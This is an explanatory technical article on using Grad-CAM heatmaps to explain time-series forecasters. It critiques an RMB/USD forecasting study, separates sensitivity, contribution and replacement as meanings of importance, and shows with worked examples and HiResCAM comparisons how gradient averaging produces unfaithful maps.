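# Grad-CAM heatmaps on time-series forecasters and whether they show real feature importance

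## Forecasting models, heatmaps and the meaning of importance

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining a neural network's output. Researchers developed it for networks that classify images. It scores each region of an image by how much that region contributed to the output, and the scores, called attributions, are displayed as a colored heatmap. Some researchers have since applied Grad-CAM to forecasters, which are models that use a window of past values of one or more variables to predict their next values. The heatmap then covers a grid of variables and past time steps, and readers tend to take a red cell as evidence that the variable's value at that time step drove the prediction. Whether they are right depends on how Grad-CAM works inside a forecaster and on what it means for an input to drive a prediction.

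### An exchange-rate forecast and its heatmap

In *Enhancing Exchange Rate Forecasting with Explainable Deep Learning Models*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Grad-CAM in this way on the exchange rate between the Chinese renminbi (RMB) and the US dollar. They began with 40 candidate variables, including interest rates, price indices, stock indices, trade figures, capital flows and other exchange rates. Most of the series are daily, and they treated monthly figures as daily ones. They rescaled the data by z-score, subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

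Forecasts from single variables were poor, so the team looked for a good subset. They used a wrapper method, which tests subsets of variables in a model and keeps the one that gives the best performance. The model was ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. The method selected ten variables: the CSI 300 (an index of Chinese shares), the US consumer price index, the Australian dollar and the euro against the US dollar, a money-supply series, Chinese imports, total trade, the spread between the ten-year US bond yield and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the US dollar index, and the date.

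They trained nine neural networks on these ten with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The shortest task was to predict 16 steps from 32, and the longest was to predict 64 from 128. TSMixer did best, with a mean absolute error of 0.032 at 16 steps and 0.063 at 64, though a convolutional network matched it at 64 steps. The runner-up, FEDformer, had errors of 0.033 and 0.086.

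These figures do not yet show that TSMixer learned anything about the exchange rate. Rates move little from one day to the next, so a forecast that repeats the latest value (the no-change or random-walk forecast) comes close. Meng and colleagues compare their nine networks only with one another. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of forecasts for the S&P 500 share index, treats this omission as a recurring fault in financial deep learning, because an error figure is not evidence of useful learning until it is compared with the no-change error on the same data. The no-change forecast is hard to beat for currencies. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues tried five machine-learning models on the monthly rate between the US and Canadian dollars, and only plain linear regression beat the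 no-change forecast by a statistically significant margin. In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026), Saidd trained nine neural forecasters on hourly prices of 12 assets, including four currency pairs. On average they predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.08% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

Meng and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to TSMixer to explain its forecasts and printed one heatmap of variables against time points, with red for high values. They read it as giving large weight to imports, total trade, the US bond spread, US consumer prices and the other currency pairs, but not to the CSI 300. They infer that fundamental economic data remain crucial for forecasting exchange rates and that the result makes machine learning look more reliable for the task. They also conclude that the visual analysis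 "further validates these models".

Meng and colleagues rest a lot on one heatmap. Grad-CAM's user must choose a layer inside the network and a single number to explain. Meng and colleagues name neither, although their TSMixer has five layers and their forecasts contain between 16 and 64 values, so a reader cannot tell which of many possible heatmaps they show. They also did not test the heatmap, for example by changing the red inputs to see whether the forecast moved more than it did when they changed the blue ones.

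The reading also barely distinguishes between the inputs. Six of the ten count as important, and only one, the CSI 300, counts as unimportant. Even that result is hard to square with the variable selection, since the wrapper had kept the CSI 300 as one of the ten most useful variables out of 40. The two results don't contradict each other, because ridge regression and TSMixer may weigh the same inputs differently, but there is no basis for choosing between them. In their abstract, Meng and colleagues also single out the euro–RMB and yen–dollar rates as key indicators, though neither is on the list of ten.

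### What goes into a forecaster and what comes out

A forecaster's look-back window is the set of past time steps it receives, and its horizon is the set of future steps it predicts. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as computing a forecast ŷ = f(x) of length T from a window x of length H, where f is a function with adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce a loss, which is some measure of the gap between ŷ and the true values. Most current designs compute all T values in one pass. With several variables, x becomes a table with one column per variable.

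In the shortest task of the exchange-rate study, the model predicts 16 rates from 320 input numbers (32 time steps of ten variables). A gradient is the rate at which one of those outputs changes when one of the inputs changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. If the gradient is 2, raising the input by 0.01 raises the forecast by about 0.02. A single window has 320 × 16 = 5,120 gradients, but its heatmap has at most 320 cells.

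Linear forecasters, the simplest kind, predict each value as a weighted sum of past values, ŷ = Wx, where W is a table of learned weights. DLinear, the best-known example, first splits the window into a smooth trend and a remainder, applies a separate set of weights to each part, and adds the results. Its gradients are the same for every window, so one can work out the role of each past step from the weights, with little need for a heatmap. Wang and colleagues report that this simple design competes with far more elaborate ones.

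A multilayer perceptron (MLP) stacks several rounds of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function between them, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. That function makes the gradients depend on the input, so the same variable can matter on Monday but not on Tuesday. TSMixer is an MLP-based model that cuts the series into short patches and passes them through MLP layers, as Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. Meng and colleagues introduce TSMixer as MLP-based but later list it with the transformers and credit its accuracy to self-attention, the defining mechanism of transformers.

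A transformer represents each piece of its input as a vector, called a token. Self-attention computes how similar each token is to every other, then rebuilds each token as a mixture of all of them, with more weight on the similar ones. A token represents a patch of consecutive time steps in PatchTST and the whole window of one variable in iTransformer. According to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of today's foundation models for forecasting, such as Chronos and TimesFM, are transformers, while a few are built on MLPs or on recurrent networks, which read a series step by step.

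Grad-CAM's inventors designed it for convolutional networks, which are also still used for forecasting. In Saidd's comparison, the convolutional ModernTCN had the lowest error in 18 of 24 cases, and PatchTST came second overall. The exchange-rate study, however, applied Grad-CAM to an MLP, where some other part of the network has to stand in for the image-like layers of a convolutional one.

### Three meanings of importance

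Suppose now that a heatmap does show which inputs were important. Important in what sense? At least three quantities go by that name, and a very small model is enough to pull them apart. Let a forecaster compute

f = 2a + 0.1b

from two variables. Today a = 0 and b = 50, so the forecast is 5. Over the past year a has averaged 1 and b has averaged 50.

| Meaning | Calculation | Score of a | Score of b |
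|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | gradient | 2 | 0.1 |
| Contribution | gradient × today's value | 0 | 5 |
| Effect of replacement | size of the change in f when the average replaces today's value | 2 | 0 |

Input a is twenty times as important as b by sensitivity, but it has no importance by contribution, because it is zero today and the whole forecast of 5 comes from b. Replacing each input with its average makes a more important again. Changing a from 0 to its average of 1 moves the forecast from 5 to 7, while b is already at its average of 50, so replacing it changes nothing. All three calculations are correct, and a heatmap of any of them would look equally convincing.

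*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, measure sensitivity, so somebody deciding where to put the next dollar should use them and choose the second investment. Explaining where a given result came from requires each investment's contribution instead. If the first investment is $100,000 and the second $1,000, the first contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

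*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no heatmap can serve both purposes, under weak formal versions of the two notions. The problem already arises in linear models. A linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters (a weight for each input and a constant), and a map with D numbers cannot represent them all. The terminology is also inconsistent. Ancona and colleagues call gradients "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, whereas *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the two words the other way round for linear models.

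Contribution and replacement both depend on a reference value, the value treated as normal. The contributions in the table use zero as the reference. Replacing b with zero instead of its average lowers the forecast by 5, exactly b's contribution. For linear models, the two measures always agree when they share a reference. The choice of reference matters for z-scored data because z-scoring makes each variable's average zero. Rewriting the small model in z-scored variables changes the contributions from 0 and 5 to −2 and 0, although every forecast stays the same. The gradients also change, because each is now the effect of one standard deviation instead of one unit. If b varies more than twenty times as widely as a, the forecast becomes more sensitive to b than to a. Meng and colleagues z-scored their data, so any importance in their heatmap is relative to an average day in their sample, and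 a different sample would shift it.

The reference matters even more in a nonlinear model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They work through the model f = x₁x₂ at the point where both inputs are 1, using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from the reference to the input. With both references at zero, each input scores 1/2. If only the first input's reference is changed to 1, the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither set of scores is wrong.

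Grad-CAM fits none of the three meanings neatly. Like contribution, it multiplies gradients by values, but the gradients are averages and the values belong to hidden features, which are quantities the network has learned to compute in its intermediate layers. Sarpong and Commey therefore class its output as an attribution for an intermediate layer, stretched to the size of the input. Unlike the contributions in the small linear model, the scores from Grad-CAM in its usual form do not add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction. Without further argument, then, a red cell in the row for trade cannot be read as the gradient of trade, its contribution, or the effect of replacing it.

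Importance can also mean how much a variable contributes to accuracy, rather than how much it influences the forecast. Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026), in *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, measured this by removing variables one after another, retraining their tree-based models after each removal, and recording how much worse the forecasts became. A variable can rank high inside a fitted model even if removing it would barely reduce accuracy, because a correlated variable can provide similar information. The heatmap in the exchange-rate study comes from a single fitted model, but the study's conclusion that fundamental data are crucial for forecasting is a claim about accuracy. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), a mathematics paper that adapts the idea behind Grad-CAM to an MLP, cautions that the inputs to which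 a network is highly sensitive often differ from those that matter most for its performance.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates these two properties for language models and argues that confusing them is dangerous, since an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can convince people whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

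Meng and colleagues defend their heatmap on the grounds that it is plausible. It shows trade, interest-rate spreads and prices in red, as an economist would expect from a textbook. Ancona and colleagues point out that people judging explanations by eye favor the ones that match their expectations over ones that may be closer to the network's behavior. This bias does most harm when a model has gone wrong. If TSMixer had in fact relied on the date, a faithful heatmap would look strange, and economists might find an unfaithful one more convincing.

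Faithfulness is harder to establish because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers who study language models rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The verdicts can vary across tasks and models, and validation remains an open problem. Forecasting has had less of this work. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note that almost all methods that check explanations against model behavior address classification. They also examined forecasters with built-in explanations and found that those explanations had poor faithfulness. If explanations can be unfaithful even in models designed to be interpretable, there is little reason to assume without testing that Grad-CAM, which was borrowed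 from image recognition, is faithful on forecasters.

### What a model uses and what moves the exchange rate

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would describe the forecaster, not the economy. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods, including all gradient-based ones, measure associations. Interpreting these associations as causes requires assumptions about how the data arose, and authors rarely state them.

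This matters for exchange rates because a variable may affect them and still be of little use to a forecaster. Economists have good theoretical reasons to think that money supplies, output, prices and interest rates move currencies. Yet Agyekum and colleagues recount that models built on these variables have generally failed to beat the no-change forecast on new data, even when given the variables' actual later values. More recent work has qualified this finding, known as the Meese–Rogoff puzzle, but has not overturned it.

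Their own results show a further limit. They explained their best machine-learning model with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory, and found that the exchange rate's most recent values and averages dominate. But the model's only inputs were the exchange rate's past and a term for the time of year. The price of oil, which they describe as linked to the Canadian dollar over the long run, could not receive a score because it was not an input. The RMB/USD study may have the opposite omission. That rate's own past is not among the ten listed variables, and Meng and colleagues do not say whether the networks also received it. If the networks did not, the heatmap could only give credit to other variables.

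Conversely, a variable with no effect on the exchange rate may still be useful to a forecaster. The study uses monthly trade figures as daily inputs, so each value stays the same for weeks and a network could use it to identify the month. Meng and colleagues do not say whether days from the same month were split across the five cross-validation folds. If they were, identifying the month would help a great deal, because exchange rates within a month lie close together. A red row for trade would then correctly show that TSMixer used the trade figures, but it would not be evidence that trade moves the renminbi.

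## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap and what averaging loses

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which is exact but works on only one type of network. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM to locate objects in photographs, using networks that had only learned to name them. In all these networks, the last convolutional layer computes a set of hidden features at each position in the image, and the values of one hidden feature across all positions form its feature map. Global average pooling then replaces each feature map with its average, and a final linear layer computes the score for a class, such as "dog", as a weighted sum of these averages.

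Write Aₖ(t) for the value of hidden feature k at position t, P for the number of positions, and wₖ for the weight that links feature k to the class. The class score is

y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/P) Σₜ Aₖ(t)

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can add up the features at each position first and the positions afterwards:

y = (1/P) Σₜ M(t), where M(t) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(t)

The numbers M(t) are the CAM heatmap. Divided by P, each one is the exact contribution of position t, and these contributions add up to the score because Zhou and colleagues set the linear layer's constant term to zero. They note that CAM also works for regression, where the output is a quantity rather than a class score, so it would be exact for a forecaster with the same final layers.

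Many networks lack the final layers that CAM requires. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers of well-known image networks and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids this retraining. In a CAM network, a small increase in Aₖ(t) raises the feature's average by 1/P of that amount and changes the score by wₖ/P of it, so the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ(t) is wₖ/P at every position. Gradients can also be computed in other networks, whatever layers follow the feature maps, so Grad-CAM uses each feature's average gradient in place of its weight.

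This averaging changes nothing in a CAM network, because all P gradients are equal. In other networks the gradients can differ between positions, and Grad-CAM replaces them all with their average.

Selvaraju and colleagues judged the choice to average gradients mainly by how well the heatmaps located objects in ImageNet photographs. Averaging the gradients gave a localization error of 59.65%, and taking the largest gradient gave 59.96%. They did not test a version that keeps the gradients separate. Localization also doesn't show which features the network used, since a heatmap that covers a dog passes the test even if the network recognized the dog by its leash. In one check of faithfulness, they covered patches of an image and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these changes and the heatmap scores averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208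 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which traces gradients back to single pixels. Grad-CAM did better than these older methods, but the agreement is weak, since identical rankings would give 1.

### The procedure on a time series

On a series, a line of positions in time replaces the image grid, and the rest of the procedure stays the same:

1. Choose a layer. Its feature maps are Aₖ(t), with t now running along the look-back window.
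2. Choose one output number y, such as the forecast for the third day, and compute its gradient with respect to every Aₖ(t).
3. Average each hidden feature's gradients over the positions to get one weight: αₖ = (1/P) Σₜ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and set negative totals to zero: G(t) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t)).
5. Stretch the P scores to the length of the look-back window.
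6. Normalize them, usually by dividing by the largest, so that the top score is 1.

For step 1, Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because its features are the most meaningful ones that still have positions. In their examples, the heatmaps got worse at earlier layers. In step 4, ReLU removes negative totals, which in a photograph tend to belong to other objects. Leaving them in raised the localization error from 59.65% to 74.98%. A forecaster has no competing classes, so ReLU discards whatever lowers the forecast.

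The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, with no retraining, which helps explain its popularity. It has hardly changed in ten years. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still averages the gradients into one weight per feature and stretches the result to the size of the image. Work on time series uses the same method. *Interpretable AI for Time-Series* (2025) uses it to mark intervals in heartbeat recordings, and *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (Atzmueller, Bohne and Windler, 2024) lists it among the methods for explaining a network that checks the voltage of car batteries for faults. These networks are classifiers, so y is a class score. In a forecaster, y is one of the predicted values, and steps 2 to 6 need no change.

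### One score per time step

Step 4 sums over the hidden features, so G has one score per position. If the positions are time steps, G has a single score for time step 5, not separate scores for the interest rate and the trade balance at that time. A standard Grad-CAM map can therefore rank time steps but not variables.

An ordinary convolutional layer for time series computes each hidden feature from all the variables at once, so the variables no longer have separate positions after the first layer. Researchers have known this since they first used CAM on time series. The 2018 review *Deep learning for time series classification* already describes the resulting map as a univariate series, with one value per time stamp.

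*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) shows the consequence with motion-sensor recordings of two badminton strokes, the smash and the clear. CAM marks the same stretch of time for every variable in a recording, so it doesn't show which part of the movement distinguishes the strokes. If the filters slide along each variable separately, each variable keeps its own row of positions, and the map gets a score for every variable at every step. However, the convolutional layers then cannot learn features that combine variables. In an exchange-rate forecaster, for example, no hidden feature in those layers could represent the gap between a US and a Chinese interest rate. Boniol and colleagues instead feed the variables to the network in many different arrangements and combine the resulting maps. They developed this method for classifiers that use global average pooling.

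Some software hides the problem. The library signxai2 contains Grad-CAM code for time series, adapted from the image code in *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020). The code computes one score per time step. If the input has more than one variable, it copies the scores once for each variable so that the output has the same shape as the input. The resulting heatmap has a row for each variable, but all the rows are identical, so averaging each row to rank the variables would give them all the same score.

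The rows in Meng and colleagues' exchange-rate heatmap differ, with imports shown in red but not the CSI 300. Either the layer they chose still had separate positions for the variables, or they did not use standard Grad-CAM.

### Stretching and normalizing the map

The last layer of a network usually has fewer positions than the input. In the image network VGG-16, the map is 14 × 14, so each score covers a 16 × 16 block of a 224 × 224 pixel image. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that this coarseness is why Grad-CAM failed to highlight some very thin bicycles in one of their examples. Grad-CAM could similarly miss a one-day spike in a price series.

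Implementations fill in the missing scores differently. Selvaraju and colleagues used bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring scores, and the signxai2 code uses the one-dimensional equivalent. Captum, a widely used library for explaining neural networks, copies the nearest score by default. Suppose a map has only two positions, with scores 0 and 8, and the look-back window has four time steps. Linear interpolation produces (0, 2.7, 5.3, 8) and copying produces (0, 0, 8, 8), so the second time step scores either 2.7 or 0 depending on a software setting.

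When a heatmap is stretched to the input's length, each of its positions covers a short piece of the input, but the position's value usually depends on a much longer piece. Take three convolutional layers whose filters are five steps wide and move two steps at a time. Each layer lengthens the piece a position depends on by the filter width minus one, times the spacing of the layer's inputs in time steps. After three layers, each position depends on 1 + 4·1 + 4·2 + 4·4 = 29 time steps, but neighboring positions are only 8 steps apart. A red block 8 steps wide therefore reflects 29 steps of input, and the cause may lie outside the block. In the heartbeat model of *Interpretable AI for Time-Series*, each position in the final convolutional layer depends on about 200 time steps. Atzmueller and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling a heatmap to the input's length may reduce its accuracy.

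Normalizing removes the scale of the scores. The maps (0, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 0, 0, 0.008) both become (0, 0, 0, 1), although the nonzero score in one is a thousand times larger. Unless all the scores are zero, every heatmap has at least one cell in the deepest red, even if nothing in the window moved the forecast much. Readers therefore cannot compare colors across normalized heatmaps, for example to conclude that last week's data mattered more in March than in June. Normalized maps also lose CAM's property of adding up to the output. *Saliency Map-Guided Knowledge Discovery for Subclass Identification with LLM-Based Symbolic Approximations* (Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller, 2025) uses such maps, with a value between 0 and 1 for each time step, to help cluster time series. This requires only the shape of a map, but a claim about how much a variable matters would also require its scale.

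### What the average removes

Stretching and normalizing blur a map or change its scale. Averaging the gradients can make it wrong. Take a forecaster with a single hidden feature and four time steps, whose feature map is (3, 1, 0, 2). Its last layer multiplies these values by the weights (0, 0, 0, 4) and adds them up:

y = 0·3 + 0·1 + 0·0 + 4·2 = 8

The whole forecast comes from step four. Setting the feature to zero at that step lowers the forecast from 8 to 0, while doing so at step one doesn't change it.

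The gradients are the weights, (0, 0, 0, 4), and their average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by 1 and returns (3, 1, 0, 2). It gives step one the highest score, although step one has no effect on the forecast, and gives step four only two thirds of that score.

Other weights with the same average produce the same map. The table compares four forecasters that share the feature map (3, 1, 0, 2). The last column shows the gradient times the feature value at each step, without averaging. Both maps are shown before ReLU.

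| Output weights | Forecast | Average gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient × feature value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 8 | 1 | (3, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 8) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | 1 | (3, 1, 0, 2) | (12, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1 | (3, 1, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 0, 2) |
| (−2, 0, 0, 2) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−6, 0, 0, 4) |

The first three forecasters use the window differently but have the same Grad-CAM map. That map is correct only for the forecaster with equal weights. The forecaster in the bottom row responds to the change between the first step and the last, as a model that follows trends might. Its positive and negative gradients cancel, so Grad-CAM returns an empty map even though the forecast depends on two of the four steps.

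It is easy to write down exactly what is missing. Split each gradient into the feature's average and a deviation from it, so that ∂y/∂Aₖ(t) = αₖ + dₖ(t). Multiplying by the feature values and adding up the features gives

Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t) · Aₖ(t) = Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(t) + Σₖ dₖ(t) Aₖ(t)

Grad-CAM keeps the first sum on the right and drops the second. In the example, the deviations are (−1, −1, −1, 3), and the dropped part is (−3, −1, 0, 6). Adding it to the part Grad-CAM keeps, (3, 1, 0, 2), restores (0, 0, 0, 8).

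Real layers have many hidden features, and the parts that averaging drops might partly cancel across them. But Grad-CAM still multiplies each feature's map by a single weight, which can be negative, and sums the results. A feature therefore adds or subtracts a lot wherever it is strongly active, whether or not the later layers use it there.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, computes

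R(t) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t) · Aₖ(t)

HiResCAM does the calculation in the last column of the table, so it returns (0, 0, 0, 8) for the worked example. It uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM and needs no more computation. It corresponds to contribution, one of the three meanings of importance in the small linear model, but applied to hidden features instead of inputs. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation describes a function that multiplies gradients and feature values position by position, so researchers who use Captum only need to sum the results over the hidden features.

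Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks that end in one linear layer. Such a network computes its output as

y = b + Σₜ Σₖ wₖ(t) Aₖ(t)

with a separate weight for each hidden feature at each position and a constant b. The gradient of y with respect to Aₖ(t) is wₖ(t). Putting this into the formula for HiResCAM gives R(t) = Σₖ wₖ(t) Aₖ(t), which is precisely what position t adds to the output. The scores of all positions add up to y − b. Grad-CAM puts the average of wₖ(t) over all positions in place of wₖ(t), and that average appears nowhere in the network's calculation.

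The proof requires the linear layer to be the only layer between the chosen feature maps and the output. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(A(1) + A(2) − 3) from two feature values. If both values are 2, both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each position a score of 2. The scores add up to 4, but the output is 1. Draelos and Carin state that neither method has a guarantee for networks with several layers after the feature maps, and that they know of no gradient-based method that has one for every network. HiResCAM does have a weaker property that holds for every network. It gives a score of zero to any position that cannot affect the output, because the gradients there are zero.

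HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree when global average pooling follows the chosen layer. The gradients are then equal across each feature map, so averaging them loses nothing. If a single linear layer comes next, both maps also equal CAM's, up to a constant factor that normalizing removes. Draelos and Carin give the image networks ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as examples. The two methods still agree if several layers follow the pooling, because the feature maps affect the output only through their averages. However, neither map is then guaranteed to be exact.

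This may explain a result in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which turned computer programs into images, classified them with MobileNetV2 and found negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. MobileNetV2 normally applies global average pooling after its last convolutional layer. If the study's version did too, the two maps had to match, so the match is not evidence that Grad-CAM would be accurate on a network without pooling.

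Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling, each with one linear layer at the end. They trained them to recognize 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs and measured how far the heatmaps lay from the true contributions of the positions. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every kind of object, as the proof guarantees for these networks. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on ResNet-34. Averaging therefore does change the maps of trained networks, but these distances have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell how misleading the maps are.

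Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of ResNet-34 heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, without telling them which was which. For most kinds of object, the workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's overlap with the objects' outlines was also slightly better, at 31.8% against 29.1%. Its maps were therefore more plausible even though they were less faithful, which could mislead a doctor reading a chest scan. Draelos and Carin show examples in which HiResCAM marks the lungs as the basis for detecting a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM marks the heart and the body wall for the same network and scan.

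The later image paper *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) also keeps a separate weight for each position, but combines several layers to locate small objects better.

### Scores for regions that cannot affect the output

The distances in Draelos and Carin's experiment count as errors only if we accept HiResCAM's formula as the truth. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) avoids this assumption by testing networks built so that part of the image cannot influence the output. Any positive score in that part is therefore an error.

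They begin with a theorem about an untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V hidden features, then ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. All weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the image are zero. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position, including those in the lower half, satisfies

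E[G] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps, and h′ × w′ is their size after pooling. ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the pixels behind the position, as the square root of the sum of their squares. The right-hand side is positive wherever at least one of those pixels is not black.

This happens because Grad-CAM's weight for each hidden feature is an average of random numbers with mean zero, and the same weight applies across the whole feature map. Wherever some feature is active, the weighted sum is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the expected score is above zero. Its size depends on how bright the pixels are, not on whether the linear layer can use them, so equally bright patches in the two halves have the same expected score. In any one random network, a position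 with an active feature has a 50% chance of a positive score, so the theorem describes an average over many networks.

Training could in principle remove the effect, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a network to classify ImageNet photographs. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which leaves 14 × 14 feature maps, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of those maps to the next layer. Neighboring positions in the maps depend on overlapping regions of the image, so some pixels under the bottom nine rows still influence the rows above. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of its area, have no influence at all. The network's first guess was still right for 66.5% of the validation images, against 71.5% for the same network without those weights fixed at zero.

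The team then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same kind in the part it could not. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom strip of another. These composites have a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they had an image generator, DALL·E 3, draw one animal on top of another. For each heatmap, they divided the square root of the summed squared scores in the unusable strip by the same quantity for the whole image, so a correct heatmap gets 0%.

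| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

A heatmap with the same score everywhere would get 49%, the square root of 24%, because these percentages are not shares of the total heat. Grad-CAM's scores in the strip are therefore well below the image's average, but they should be zero. In some printed examples, the animal in the strip is clearly highlighted. The results vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

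Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do about as badly as Grad-CAM in the table, although they use no gradients. They find each hidden feature's weight by changing the input or removing the feature, then running the network again. They do badly because, like Grad-CAM, they give each feature one weight for all positions, so switching to either of them would not fix the problem.

HiResCAM scores zero because the blocked positions have zero gradients, but it also misses pixels that can affect the output. After stretching, its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no influence. Pixels in the other 37% can affect the output through positions higher up. An exact map of a late layer can therefore be a poor map of the input, because convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships only roughly. Draelos and Carin had called stretching acceptable because these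 networks typically preserve such relationships.

### Why forecasters are exposed to this fault

Both papers measured image networks, so a forecaster's Grad-CAM map could be more or less accurate than their results suggest. The algebra also applies to forecasters, because it requires only that y is a number and that the feature maps have positions. This covers the dropped deviations, the exactness of HiResCAM before a single linear layer, and the agreement of the two methods under global average pooling. The proof about random networks also works for a time series if stretches of time steps replace patches of pixels. In z-scored data, ‖m‖ is large where values are far from their averages. The heatmap for an untrained forecaster of this kind would therefore tend to be reddest around unusual values, even at positions that could not affect the forecast.

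Forecasters also have more reason than image classifiers to treat positions differently. An image classifier should recognize a dog anywhere in a photograph, and global average pooling suits that task because, as Boniol and colleagues note, it makes the output independent of where a pattern occurs. In a time series, a value's position shows how old it is. Yesterday's exchange rate and the rate from three months ago have different uses in a forecast, so a good forecaster will often give them very different weights, and averaging loses the most information when weights differ this way.

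The no-change forecast is an extreme case, with a weight of 1 on the latest value and 0 on all the others. Suppose the last four values of an exchange rate are 7.3, 7.2, 7.1 and 7.0, and treat the input as the only feature map. The forecast is 7.0, and HiResCAM returns (0, 0, 0, 7.0). Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.25 and returns (1.825, 1.800, 1.775, 1.750), which ranks the oldest value first and the latest last. Dividing by the largest score makes all four cells almost equally red. If the software instead rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, the latest value, which is the only one the forecast used, becomes the bluest cell.

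## Choosing which forecast value to explain

Grad-CAM explains a single output number. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class, but a forecaster predicts many values, so the user must pick one or combine them. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any output with a gradient, so the method does not specify which forecast value to explain.

Forecasting studies often do not state which forecast value their heatmaps explain. *Explainable Parallel RCNN with Novel Feature Representation for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) applies Grad-CAM to a network that predicts 96 values, the water levels at four stations for each of the next 24 hours. It describes the starting point only as "the gradient of the target values", which could mean the gradient of one value, of their sum or of something else. A user can also get the gradient of the sum without deliberately choosing it,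 because TensorFlow returns that when given several outputs. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of image studies, argues that a link to a code repository can replace a description of the method only if the gradient target and the aggregation procedure are clear.

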